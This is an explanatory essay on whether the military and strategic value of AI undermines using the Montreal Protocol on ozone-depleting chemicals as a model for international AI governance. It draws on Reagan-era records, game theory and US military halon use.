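# Military and Strategic Value as an Obstacle to Governing AI on the Model of the Ozone Treaty

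## What is the argument that military value separates AI from ozone?

Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to limit, and later to end, the production and use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Every country has since joined, and the ozone layer is on course to recover. People who want international limits on artificial intelligence (AI) often cite the treaty as evidence that states can restrain a profitable technology together. One objection is that governments see AI, unlike refrigerants and spray cans, as a source of military and strategic power, and that states bargain over power differently than over pollution.

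### The chemicals and the treaty

Ozone is a molecule of three oxygen atoms. A thin layer of it in the stratosphere absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, which causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops and marine life. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic chemicals that manufacturers put into refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans, foams and solvents, partly because they react with almost nothing. This stability also lets them reach the stratosphere intact, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂), loses it to a free oxygen atom (ClO + O → Cl + O₂), and can repeat this cycle thousands of times. Halons, related chemicals used to fight fires, release bromine, which drives a similar cycle more efficiently, so a kilogram of halon destroys more ozone than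 a kilogram of CFC.

In 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, proposed that CFCs endangered ozone. Susan Solomon, an atmospheric scientist who later took measurements in Antarctica, recalled in *The Crisis That United Humanity*, a 2025 episode of the podcast Your Undivided Attention, that they expected a change of only about 5 percent after a century. In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. According to DENIX's *The Ozone Hole and the Montreal Protocol*, a history on the US Defense Department's environmental website, its 28 signatories promised to cooperate in research and exchange information but accepted no restrictions on any chemical. Such a treaty, called a framework convention, creates a forum and leaves binding duties to later protocols. That May, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica,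 where about half the ozone was disappearing.

Diplomats finished the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, nine months after formal talks opened. The first limits were modest, but the parties tightened them twice in the next five years. *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), adopted in London that June, replaced a 50% cut with a complete phase-out, citing the expert assessments that the treaty requires. The parties also agreed to meet again in 1992 with the aim of speeding up the phase-out, which they did in Copenhagen that year.

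| Agreement | CFCs, developed countries | Halons, developed countries |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze at the 1986 level, then half that level from 1998 | Freeze at the 1986 level from 1992 |
| London, 1990 | 50% of the 1986 level from 1995, 15% from 1997, zero from 2000 | 50% from 1995, zero from 2000, except for essential uses |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Zero from 1996 | Zero from 1994 |

Membership also grew gradually. Solomon said on the podcast that the first group was some 25 countries, and the rest joined later. The Center for Humane Technology (2025), which produces the podcast, wrongly writes on the episode's page that all 198 UN member nations came together in Montreal to sign. The U.S. government describes the protocol as the first treaty that every country in the world has ratified. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a 2026 paper on how states leave such treaties,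 notes that no party has ever used the withdrawal clause. According to *Climate action whose time is here* in The New Indian Express, countries have phased out nearly 99 percent of the banned substances, and ozone should return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica. The article also reports that Mostafa Tolba, the Egyptian scientist who ran the UN's environment programme during the negotiations, called the protocol a "start and strengthen" agreement.

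### What advocates want to copy

The term "ozone template" covers the features of the treaty that people propose to reuse. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024), which looks for lessons in the treaty for another technology, describes all of them:

- Each government accepts a binding, numerical limit on what it produces and consumes, and the parties lower the limits over time.
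- Panels of independent experts report on the science, the substitutes and the costs before the parties review the controls, which they do at least every four years.
- Members restrict trade in the chemicals with states that stay outside, which gives reluctant governments a reason to join.
- Poorer states get longer timetables and help with the cost of switching, through a Multilateral Fund that had received $5 billion by November 2023.
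- The parties can allow narrow exemptions where users have no adequate alternative.

Tristan Harris, who co-hosts the podcast, presented this history as a blueprint for AI. Solomon was less sure, because she thought there might be a big difference in public demand. Americans had given up spray cans before the treaty existed, whereas AI companies expect enormous profits and, in her view, most people do not understand what AI is. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) credits the ozone treaty's success to clear scientific consensus, available substitutes and money for developing countries, and adds that AI has "more immediate competitive implications" than environmental problems do. The podcast hosts also raised rivalry between states when they imitated the reasoning of AI companies: "if we don't do it, China will."

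Some advocates list the ozone treaty alongside weapons treaties. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, cites the Montreal Protocol right after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. The talk offers these treaties only as signs that states have done comparable things before. Grouping them is fine for that purpose, but the military objection depends on distinguishing environmental treaties from weapons treaties.

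### Shared harm and mutual fear

An environmental agreement addresses a harm that its members share. One country's CFCs thin the ozone layer over its own territory and every other country's. President Ronald Reagan called ozone depletion a global problem "both in terms of its causes and its effects." A government that cuts its emissions may resent the cost or envy neighbours who do less, but those neighbours cannot use their extra emissions to attack it.

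Arms control is an agreement between potential enemies to limit weapons or their use. Each side wants to prevent harm from the other. A state that keeps its word while its rival cheats may be unable to win a war or resist threats.

Game theory makes the contrast more exact. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on why groups fail to cooperate, works with four payoffs: *R* when both sides cooperate, *P* when neither does, *T* for cheating on a partner who cooperates, and *S* for cooperating with a partner who cheats. In the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of this problem, T > R > P > S. The paper measures the pull of cheating by the ratio

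τ = (T − R) / (R − P),

which compares the extra gain from cheating with the gain from cooperating at all. Below 1, the paper rates cooperation as structurally feasible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that R is 10 and P is 0. A country that cheats on an ozone treaty keeps some cheap refrigerant, so T might be 11 and τ is 0.1. If cheating on a weapons treaty brought dominance over a rival, T might be 40 and τ would be 3. The ratio leaves out S, and S may be where the two kinds of agreement differ most. An honest party to the ozone treaty loses a little when another party cheats. An honest party to a weapons treaty may lose its independence.

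That difference affects how much checking an agreement needs. Under the ozone treaty, governments report their own production, consumption and trade each year, and a committee of ten member states follows up on shortfalls, largely by naming the country concerned and helping it to comply. The system has gaps. In 2018 scientists reported unexpected emissions of CFC-11, a chemical banned since 2010, and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a British campaign group, traced them to illegal production and use in China. China took some early action, and no other government had a reason to start making CFC-11 in response. *From Particles to Policy* (2026), a paper on governing proposals to cool the planet with reflective particles, points out that nuclear rivals have relied on satellites, on-site inspections and detailed exchanges of data. It also attributes much of the ozone treaty's success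 to a choice of quantities that governments could measure directly. Both kinds of agreement therefore need measurable quantities, but the parties to the ozone treaty could rely on one another for most of the measurement.

### The argument in steps

The case against the ozone template runs as follows.

1. CFCs gave no state power over another.
2. The leading state in 1987, the United States, wanted limits on them.
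3. Governments now see AI as a source of national power.
4. The leading state in AI, again the United States, wants to stay ahead of its rivals.
5. Limits on AI would therefore resemble arms control, which succeeds less often than environmental cooperation and needs more checking.

The first two statements are historical claims that records from the 1980s can confirm or refute. Statements 3 and 4 are about present policy. The evidence for them is what governments publish, buy and refuse to sign, and a new president or a serious accident could make them out of date. The last is a theoretical generalisation about how states behave when they fear each other, and testing it requires the record of many agreements.

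The claim that CFCs gave states no power needs qualifying, because armed forces relied on some of the chemicals in the treaty. In 1989 the US Defense Department ordered its services to secure CFCs and halons for "mission-critical" uses, and halons put out fires in tanks and aircraft. These chemicals had military value but not competitive value, since a country could not overtake a rival by producing more halon. The argument depends only on the lack of competitive value, but the example also shows that military use alone does not put a technology beyond the reach of a treaty.

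The American position in 1987 matters because the United States was close to being a hegemon, a state powerful enough to shape an international agreement largely by its own choice. It accounted for about one-third of the world's production and consumption of CFCs. The State Department calls the US role in the negotiations instrumental, and although it is describing its own government, few dispute that Washington pushed for strong controls, whatever its reasons.

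In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, Muhammad Amir argues that a coordinated pause in AI development assumes that states will restrain a technology they associate with "survival, influence, and military advantage." He thinks neither Washington nor Beijing would slow down without confirmation that the other was doing the same. Recent American statements fit this argument. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, rejected any centralised international control of AI at the UN Security Council in September 2026. Yet the article also reports that Washington and Beijing agreed in the same period on a mechanism for communicating about AI incidents, so wanting to stay ahead evidently doesn't rule out some cooperation.

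The claim about power is stronger the more power governments expect from AI. *The Tragedy of Productivity* scores how hard several problems are to solve by cooperation, based on ratings of five conditions such as the incentive to defect and the difficulty of enforcement. AI governance scores 3,981 and climate change 1,000, but the AI score assumes transformative breakthroughs, meaning AI that matches or far exceeds human ability. The paper scores competition over current AI at about 1,000, the same as climate change, arguing that several competitors can survive a gap in capability. The ratings are the paper's own judgments, so the exact figures mean little. The direction is still plausible, because a government that expects AI to be one useful technology among many has less to fear from a treaty than one that expects the leader to win everything.

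Research on weapons supports the theoretical step. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) holds that states resist regulating a weapon of high military value even when it can do great harm, and that this value competes with how horrible people perceive the weapon to be. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2022) similarly cites the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who lists a weapon's proven military or strategic usefulness among eight factors that influence whether a ban succeeds. Even the better arms control agreements have violators, and some have collapsed, including the treaties on anti-ballistic missiles and intermediate-range nuclear forces.

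Military value does not necessarily put agreement out of reach. From 1972 to 2010 Washington and Moscow repeatedly accepted numerical limits on nuclear forces, the weapons they valued most, once each could credibly verify the other's compliance. Comparing the ozone treaty with the average arms control treaty also exaggerates the gap in success between environmental and arms control agreements, because the ozone treaty is among the most successful environmental agreements ever made. Governments have done much worse on climate change.

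Several people who want a treaty on AI have already turned to arms control as a model. The preamble of the draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It refers to "prior arms control and nonproliferation agreements". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the computation used in AI training and track the chips that perform it. The proposal centres on verification because the parties do not trust each other.

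The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence-policy institute, also rejects that model. It says that treating AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap is a category error, because AI is a general-purpose capability and the contest is over the industrial base behind it. If the institute is right, the fifth step understates the difficulty, because inspectors would have no stock of warheads to count. But a general-purpose technology also has, as CFCs did, many uses that threaten no other state, and rivals need not trust each other before agreeing on rules for those uses.

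## Why did the United States lead the ozone negotiations?

Part of the case against using the ozone treaty as a model for AI is that the most powerful country of the 1980s wanted limits on CFCs. Declassified papers from the Reagan administration support this, but they also show that several departments tried to weaken the American position only months before the treaty. Reagan overruled them in June 1987. He had strong domestic reasons to do so, and his officials treated the Soviet Union mainly as another producer of CFCs.

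### The plan that State and the EPA prepared

Between 1983 and 1985 American negotiators wanted every country to ban CFCs in aerosol cans. The United States had already banned most of those uses in 1978, so the proposal would have required little of American companies, and the talks failed. In late 1986 the State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) prepared a much more demanding plan. Richard Benedick, the head of the American delegation, later summarised it for his superiors in *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (Benedick, 1987). The original negotiating authority called for an early freeze on emissions, scheduled cuts that could eventually reach 95 percent, and regular scientific reviews that could change which chemicals were covered, the timetable or the target.

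The State Department had a tactical reason for seeking a phaseout. If a treaty merely capped emissions, developing countries could claim a fair share of the permitted total. If the chemicals were being phased out, those countries would have less reason to build up an industry around them.

Talks resumed in Geneva in December 1986 under the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). The third round, in April 1987, produced a draft called the chairman's text, with these controls:

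- a freeze at 1986 levels within two years of the treaty's entry into force;
- an automatic 20% cut after four years;
- a further 30% cut, either after six years if a majority of the parties approved it, or after eight years unless two-thirds voted to stop it.

Half the parties could stop the six-year version of the 30% cut by withholding approval, whereas the eight-year version was automatic and just over a third could keep it in place. Lee Thomas, the EPA's administrator, wanted the automatic version because a firm schedule would give companies a reason to invest in substitutes. His agency had some evidence for this. According to draft testimony in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *330* (2024), a folder of White House files, a panel of chemists, engineers and toxicologists had concluded that the lack of a market was holding back substitutes, and that companies could sell them within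 six years if regulation made the old chemicals expensive enough. CFC-12, a common refrigerant, cost about 70 cents a pound, and DuPont, a leading manufacturer, expected to charge between two and four dollars for the replacement.

### Opposition in the cabinet

A treaty on CFCs would require new domestic regulations, so the dispute went to the Domestic Policy Council, a cabinet committee under Attorney General Edwin Meese. According to the National Security Archive (2024), a research institute that has published many of the papers, the doubters included the Departments of the Interior, Commerce and Agriculture, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House science office and parts of the White House staff. Interior Secretary Donald Hodel led them.

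The doubters reopened the debate over the science. In February 1987, Paul Gigot, a journalist working at the White House for a year, asked whether the administration had ever decided that the evidence justified a phase-down. He preferred a freeze and warned that the existing policy aligned Reagan with Germany's Green Party. Others insisted on mandatory compliance checks, votes weighted by production, and participation by nearly every country that might make CFCs. Benedick also wanted all of these, but he thought the Interior Department and the science office were raising them to prevent a treaty.

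The scientific doubts had some basis. In its draft Senate testimony that May, the EPA still treated the cause of the Antarctic ozone hole as unsettled, although early results pointed to chlorine. The agency's reviewers also said they could not quantify any risk except skin cancer. Officials therefore based their decisions largely on computer models, which predicted serious global ozone losses by the middle of the next century.

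State and the EPA replied that a treaty with only the 20% cut might be worse than none, because it would give the impression that governments had dealt with the problem. The Domestic Policy Council met on 20 May but failed to agree. On 29 May John Negroponte, an assistant secretary of state, asked Secretary of State George Shultz to intervene. He blamed the delay on opposition from certain agencies (Negroponte, 1987, *Ozone Negotiations*). Shultz wrote to Meese on 1 June that agreement was within reach largely on American terms. He argued that a retreat would embarrass the United States abroad and provoke Congress, and he proposed taking the matter to the president if the objectors would not yield. Meese answered the next day that the existing process would give every interested cabinet member a hearing (the National Security Archive has also published this letter).

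### The cost-benefit analysis

The Council of Economic Advisers, the president's own economists, usually opposed environmental regulation, so its support for a strong treaty surprised people. In its talking points for a meeting with Reagan, *Domestic Policy Council with the President* (1987), the council admitted that it had been sceptical at first and compared environmentalists of the past to the boy who cried wolf.

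Their estimate is in a 15 May memorandum by Thomas Moore, a member of the council, in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *05/20/1987 (2:00pm) Domestic Policy Council Meeting re Stratospheric Ozone* (1987). Moore started from the EPA's projections of skin-cancer deaths among Americans then alive or born by 2075. He gave each avoided death a standard monetary value, discounted benefits far in the future, and compared the total with the cost of controls.

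| Step | US deaths avoided | Moore's economic finding |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze plus 20% cut | 992,900 | Costs of at most $13 billion; benefits about 100 times the costs |
| Additional 30% cut | 78,700 | Benefits of $106 billion; a much smaller ratio, but apparently still justified |

The second row implies a discounted value of about $1.3 million per life ($106 billion divided by 78,700). The first implies total benefits of more than $1 trillion. Moore called his figure a lower bound because he left out cataracts, non-fatal cancers and crop damage. But he also assumed that nobody would change their behaviour, which pushed the estimate up. Hodel was relying on such changes when he suggested that people could wear hats and dark glasses. The economists replied that people value being able to go outside without such precautions, so staying out of the sun would be a loss too.

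The totals depended heavily on assumptions. In its draft testimony, the EPA estimated that a worldwide freeze would prevent 1.8 million American deaths, nearly twice Moore's number for a stricter policy. The same testimony put the cost of freezing the two main CFCs at about $200 million up to 2000, while industry estimated about $1 billion for a freeze. These differences hardly affect the conclusion on the first steps, because even a tenth of the benefits Moore estimated would be ten times the costs. The calculation counted only American lives, so the United States stood to gain from a treaty even if it gave no weight to anyone else's health.

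The National Security Archive calls the analysis a major break in the debate. The analysis probably strengthened the case for acting at all, but most departments already accepted the freeze and the 20% cut. They disagreed about the 30% cut, which Moore found would save only about 8 percent as many lives. He also expected better cost estimates later. In early June, Benedick still listed the Council of Economic Advisers among the bodies whose staff might be questioning an automatic second cut.

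### Reagan's decision

Reagan met the Domestic Policy Council on 18 June. He wrote in his diary that day: "Right now I don't have the answers." The Domestic Policy Council had prepared a memorandum listing the options and each department's vote, which the State Department later printed, with a record of Reagan's initials, in its documentary series *Foreign Relations of the United States*. The main divisions were these:

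| Question | Option Reagan chose, with its supporters | Alternatives, with their supporters |
|---|---|---|
| 20% cut | Automatic unless two-thirds of the parties reverse it: State, EPA, Justice, Energy, Health, Trade Representative, Council on Environmental Quality; Commerce and Defense, except for CFC-113 | Only if a majority approves: Interior. No scheduled cut: White House science office |
| Further 30% cut | Automatic unless two-thirds reverse it: State, EPA | Only if a majority approves: Defense, Justice, Energy, Health, Trade Representative, Council on Environmental Quality. No scheduled cut: Interior, Commerce, science office |
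| Credit for the 1978 aerosol ban | Do not ask for it: State, EPA, Justice, Health, Energy, Trade Representative | Ask for it: Interior, Council on Environmental Quality, science office |

Reagan sided with two agencies against nine on the 30% cut. The recorded votes show that the usual list of objectors is partly wrong. The National Security Archive counts the Trade Representative as an opponent, but that office supported the automatic 20% cut and wanted a vote only on the second cut. OMB is not in the recorded votes, although its staff had questioned the 30% cut.

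The Defense Department took a middle position. It backed the automatic 20% cut for every chemical except CFC-113, a solvent for cleaning metal and electronics, because the military used it and had no substitute. It accepted the 30% cut only with a majority vote. Defense therefore did not lead the resistance, and the Archive does not name it among the objectors, but it wanted a weaker treaty than State and the EPA did. Reagan's instructions, issued on 25 June (White House, 1987), still included CFC-113 in the 20% cut.

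It is still unclear why Reagan chose as he did in the week after the meeting. National Security Archive researchers suggest that the economists' work mattered, and add that the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened the conservatives around him. Benedick credited Shultz's private interventions. Shultz told documentary makers that Reagan's own surgery and love of the outdoors may have made the danger real to him. Lee Thomas told TIME that Reagan became especially supportive once it was clear that business backed a treaty and that alternatives would have a market.

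### What the United States wanted from a treaty

The health estimates explain why the administration wanted fewer CFCs. Two other pressures led it to seek a treaty that would bind its competitors as well.

American law might soon have forced Washington to act alone. Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA had to propose controls on any substance that might "reasonably be anticipated" to harm the stratosphere and endanger public health. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had sued the agency, and the settlement required it to publish a proposed decision by December 1987. A State Department lawyer judged that a decision to do nothing would not survive in court, according to *U.S. Climate Change Policy in the 1980s* (Wampler, 2015). On 5 June 1987 the Senate voted 80 to 2 for a resolution urging a prompt, automatic cut of at least 50%, and bills in both houses would have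 imposed cuts of up to 95% on American companies regardless of what other countries did.

US-only controls would have raised costs for American manufacturers but not for their foreign competitors, and they would not have saved the ozone layer. In the prisoner's dilemma this is the payoff *S*. A treaty would have held American companies and their competitors to the same rules. The Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which represented producers and users, opposed all controls until September 1986, when it accepted a limit on the growth of production worldwide. By June 1987 industry officially supported a global freeze. The State Department heard informally that companies could live with a 20% cut, though they still opposed it in public.

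Reagan also told the delegation to seek restrictions on CFC-related imports from countries that refused to join or broke the rules, so that no country could profit by staying out.

### Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union

Other large producers moved more slowly. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in France to Multiple Recipients* (1986), the European Community, Japan and the Soviet Union all went beyond their earlier positions at the December 1986 session but still wanted delay. The Community, supported by Japan, asked to postpone the next round from February to April. The Soviet delegation wanted no further session until UNEP's governing body had met in June and settled which chemicals the talks should cover.

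Positions had shifted by May 1987. The State Department's *Domestic Policy Council Proposed Guidance for Ozone Protocol Negotiations*, which Benedick drafted, records that the European Community had formally proposed a 20% cut much like the American one. The Community and Japan preferred that the second phase, a 30% cut, require a majority vote. Canada, the Nordic countries, Austria, Switzerland and New Zealand wanted it to be automatic, and the Soviet Union was leaning the same way. This contradicts the National Security Archive's statement that the Soviet Union, like the Community and Japan, firmly opposed the second phase. Soviet delegates may have opposed it earlier, but by the spring of 1987 they were closer to the American position than some American allies were.

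The Americans also wanted voting power to reflect production. The Vienna Convention gave each country one vote, so a group of small countries could in principle outvote the United States and the European Community, which together made about three-quarters of the world's CFCs. The State Department suggested requiring a majority of the parties that also accounted for half or two-thirds of 1986 production and imports. The Montreal Protocol adopted a modified version, under which any change to the limits needed the votes of two-thirds of the parties, representing at least half of all members' consumption.

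In September the Americans went further and proposed that the treaty take effect only after every country with at least 10% of world production had ratified it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Move May Stall Ozone-Layer Treaty*. This would have given Japan and the Soviet Union a veto. An EPA official called the veto more symbolic than real, since Washington expected all the major producers to join. The Soviet Union supported the proposal, but Canada, France, Australia, New Zealand and several Scandinavian countries opposed it. The head of New Zealand's delegation compared the proposal to "basing votes at the International Whaling Commission on the size of your catch." The final text required eleven ratifications from states that accounted for two-thirds of 1986 consumption.

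Moscow also obtained a concession. Article 2(6) let a country add to its 1986 baseline the output of CFC plants already under construction or contract, provided it finished them by the end of 1990 and kept its consumption to half a kilogram per person. The Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer* listed the Soviet plants among several loopholes, along with a ten-year exemption for developing countries and extra production for export to them. David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council thought the loopholes would reduce the promised 50% cut to about 35%.

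### Was American leadership decisive?

The State Department's *U.S. Position Paper UNEP Ozone Layer Protocol Negotiations* (1987) says that the United States had "assumed a leadership role" in December 1986 by arguing for a scheduled phase-down. Benedick, in his later history of the negotiations, called American leadership vital to a treaty with firm dates, and Wampler, who edited an earlier collection of the papers, agrees. Good evidence supports this view. The chairman's text followed an American structure, and West German and Japanese officials said that American arguments had led them to reconsider their positions. The cuts in the final treaty, 20% and then 30%, are the ones Reagan told his delegation to seek.

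However, Benedick was judging his own work, and the papers come overwhelmingly from the government he served. They also contain evidence for other explanations. In April 1987 Tolba, the head of UNEP, gathered the heads of the main delegations in a small group, which wrote the chairman's text. In a memorandum of 8 May, published by the National Security Archive, Negroponte credited Tolba's "effective leadership" with bringing agreement within reach, and Benedick also thought Tolba was essential.

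Science and industry also mattered, but their influence is harder to separate from American policy. Shultz attributed the growing consensus on the danger largely to NASA and the US government's atmospheric scientists, so part of science's influence was American. Industry's change of mind explains the freeze better than it explains the 50% cut, which companies had not asked for.

The United States also failed to get much of what it wanted. Other governments had rejected an aerosol ban and American requests for credit for having adopted one early, and in 1987 they did not accept the 95% target or the 10% veto. If Hodel had won in June, Europe and Japan would probably still have agreed to a freeze and a 20% cut. American leadership seems to have affected how strict the treaty was, and perhaps how soon it came, more than whether there was one. On this evidence, American hegemony in the ozone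 talks consisted of being a large producer with persuasive officials, and the United States still needed other governments' consent.

### Rivalry with Moscow

The Cold War had little effect on the ozone talks in 1987. The National Security Council's April plan, *U.S. Negotiating Strategy for UNEP Ozone Protocol Negotiations*, asked that all major producers sign and did not mention what the Soviet Union might gain from the treaty. In September, Soviet and American delegates took the same side against several U.S. allies. The United States then signed a treaty that allowed its main military rival to expand its CFC industry, and the State Department had already advised against relying on routine inspections of CFC plants.

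These choices make sense because CFCs gave neither country a strategic advantage. The new Soviet plants meant slightly more ozone loss and perhaps fewer sales for American companies. A treaty that let Moscow finish a few missile factories would have raised military concerns. Washington now limits China's access to advanced AI chips partly because it expects AI to affect military power.

Better relations between the United States and the Soviet Union may also have helped. Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty abolishing intermediate-range nuclear missiles in December 1987, three months after Montreal, so the ozone agreement does not show how the two countries would have behaved when relations were worse. Defence did affect the terms for halons. Benedick advised that the delegation should accept no more than a freeze on them, and Soviet negotiators had also raised questions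 about them.

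## Did armed forces depend on ozone-depleting chemicals, and how did the treaty treat them?

Armed forces depended on ozone-depleting chemicals. In the 1980s American tanks, warships and military aircraft carried halons to put out fires, and CFCs cooled their weapons and cleaned their electronics. The Montreal Protocol allowed for these uses by limiting how much of each chemical a country could make or import, while letting users keep what they had. The US Army still uses halon and expects to need it until 2050.

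### What the chemicals did

The digits in a halon's name count its carbon, fluorine, chlorine and bromine atoms, in that order, so a molecule of halon 1301 has one carbon atom, three fluorine atoms, no chlorine and one bromine atom. Bromine makes halons useful for fighting fires because it interrupts the chain reactions that keep a flame burning, but it also destroys ozone.

Most other firefighting agents are poorly suited to small spaces full of people and electronics. Water works poorly on burning fuel and live electrical equipment. Dry powder puts fires out quickly but can ruin machinery and takes a long time to clean up. Carbon dioxide leaves no mess, but the concentration needed to put out a fire is lethal. Halon 1301 is safe to breathe at the concentrations that fire systems use. This mattered most in tanks, where a hit can ignite fuel in the crew compartment and the system has to stop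 the explosion in a fraction of a second with the crew still inside.

Park, McCarson and colleagues, in *U.S. Military Halon Bank Management Study*, write that a halon replacement must have little effect on ozone, have acceptable toxicity, leave no residue, and be effective. They thought it very easy to find a chemical with any three of these properties and difficult to find one with all four.

| Chemical | Ozone destroyed per kilogram (CFC-11 = 1) | Main military uses |
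|---|---|---|
| Halon 1301 | 10 | Tank crew compartments, aircraft engines, ships' machinery rooms |
| Halon 1211 | 3 | Extinguishers on flight lines and aircraft carriers |
| CFC-12, CFC-114 | 1 | Cooling aboard ships and submarines and in weapon systems |
| CFC-113 | 0.8 | Cleaning circuit boards and missile guidance parts |

The values in the middle column come from McCarson and Tapscott's (1995) study for the US Air Force, *Impact to USAF from National and International Restrictions on Use of Ozone-Depleting Substances*. The study also reports that the US armed forces used 4,255 metric tons of CFCs and 1,212 metric tons of halons in 1989. Halons were only 22 percent of this by weight, but they would have done about two-thirds of the damage to the ozone layer if all of it had escaped into the air.

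Most of these uses had civilian equivalents. Air conditioning a barracks is much like air conditioning a hotel, and the Defense Department expected to adopt whatever replacements industry developed for such shared uses. The exceptions included cooling for weapons aboard ships and fire suppression in combat vehicles. Chemical companies concentrated their research on the largest markets, so the military would have to pay for much of the work on those uses.

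### The 1991 audit

In *Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (1991), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the Defense Department was preparing for the phase-out. GAO reported that the department bought about 12 million pounds of the regulated chemicals in 1989 and over 16 million pounds in 1990. The increase doesn't necessarily show growing dependence, because the 1989 figure left out methyl chloroform, a common solvent.

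The department knew more about its purchases of these chemicals than about how it used them. For the Air Force study, McCarson and Tapscott first tried to trace the use of CFCs and halons at one base, Kirtland in New Mexico. The supply office there kept purchase records for only a month because its computer had little space, and it had no paper copies. They gave up on the survey and relied on estimates that the services had sent to Congress.

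Military rules also spread the use of the chemicals well beyond the armed forces. More than 9,600 military specifications and standards required contractors to use them, about 900 directly and the rest indirectly. The Defense Department could reject a product that did not comply as defective, and many manufacturers followed the same specifications for civilian goods. By September 1991 the department had revised one of these specifications and standards.

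That revision concerned CFC-113, the solvent that Defense had wanted to leave out of the first cut in 1987 because it had no substitute. In March 1988 the military, the EPA and industry set up a working group to compare ways of cleaning circuit boards. The group spent about a year measuring how well CFC-113 performed, then tested alternatives against it and found eight solvents that cleaned as well or better. In February 1991 the department published a new soldering standard that no longer required CFC-113. Defense seems to have lacked a substitute in 1987 partly because too little testing had been done. Substitutes were harder to find for other uses, and the Air Force still classed as critical the large quantities of CFC-113 and methyl chloroform used to make guidance systems for intercontinental missiles.

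The auditors found little urgency elsewhere. The Navy was replacing carbon dioxide extinguishers with halon ones in the electronics rooms of more than 200 warships, and the Air Force was fitting halon systems to its new C-17 and B-2 aircraft. The department estimated that testing and approving new materials for its most important uses would cost about $250 million. Yet the president's budget left out the $8.1 million that the Navy wanted for eleven research projects in 1991, and the Navy found less than $2 million from other sources.

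The department sorted its uses into three groups. Mission-critical uses directly affected combat capability, essential uses supported combat equipment indirectly, and the rest were nonessential. Only mission-critical uses could continue indefinitely after production ended. The services differed widely in which uses they labeled mission-critical.

| Share of 1989 use labelled mission-critical | Halons | CFCs |
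|---|---|---|
| Army | 1% | 0% |
| Air Force | 76% | 23% |
| Navy | 91% | 46% |
| All services | 56% | 29% |

These figures mostly reflect how broadly each service interpreted the definition of "mission-critical." The Army counted only explosion suppression in the crew and turret areas of vehicles such as the Abrams tank. The Navy counted all refrigeration, cleaning and fire-fighting aboard ships and aircraft, including the cold rooms for sailors' food. Both services used halon 1211 extinguishers to protect aircraft, but only the Navy classed this use as mission-critical, while the Army called it essential. An Army official told the auditors that a broader definition would make it harder to persuade units in the field to switch. The Office of the Secretary of Defense had not challenged any service's interpretation.

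The Army's 1 percent is therefore a poor guide to its dependence on ozone-depleting chemicals. According to the history on DENIX, the Army later added helicopter engines, vehicle engine compartments and watercraft to its list. The wide range shows how much a military exemption can grow or shrink when its users define it.

Most of the auditors' advice took effect. GAO later reported that the department had narrowed the definition of mission-critical to uses connected with weapon systems, which greatly reduced the number of uses that could continue. Congress also barred new defence contracts after June 1993 from requiring the most damaging chemicals without a senior procurement official's approval. The department refused only to set up a system for tracking each use, arguing that scarcity would end most uses anyway once production stopped.

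### How the treaty accommodated military users

Military uses of halons influenced the terms for them before the treaty existed. In the US Department of State's *Proposed Guidance for Ozone Protocol Negotiations* of May 1987, Benedick recommended treating halons separately because the United States did "not want to go beyond a freeze on them," given their "defense uses." The final treaty followed this advice, and its freeze on halons began more than two years after its freeze on CFCs.

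The treaty also left use alone. It limits two quantities, production and consumption, and the second does not have its everyday meaning:

consumption = production + imports − exports

Under this definition, a navy that refills an extinguisher from a tank in its own warehouse consumes nothing. Halon that a technician recovers from an old computer room and puts into a helicopter doesn't count either. The Clean Air Act, which Congress amended in 1990 to carry out the treaty in the United States, also restricted production but not use, so the Defense Department could accept a complete end to production if it already had enough halon.

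The parties agreed in London to end halon production except for essential uses, and they set the conditions for that exception at the Copenhagen meeting in November 1992. Under the rule, which Park and colleagues quote, a country could make or import new halon for an essential use only if it had taken all economically feasible steps to minimise that use and its emissions, and if existing stocks of banked or recycled halon could not meet the need.

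The treaty has no separate exemption for defence, but the amended US Clean Air Act allowed exceptions for uses critical to national security, within limits on quantity and time. The Copenhagen rule still made it hard for a government to claim new halon while it had usable stocks, so governments had to turn first to the halon in old equipment. According to the Australian Department of Agriculture, which runs that country's halon bank, recycled or reused halon has supplied all remaining critical fire-protection uses since the phase-out.

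Developed countries stopped producing halons two years before CFCs, even though armed forces labelled a larger share of their halons than of their CFCs as mission-critical, and defence had been the reason for sparing halons any cuts in 1987. Halon production could end sooner because halon stays in its cylinder until there is a fire, a test or a leak, so by the early 1990s owners had accumulated large amounts they could recover, whereas CFC solvents evaporate as people use them.

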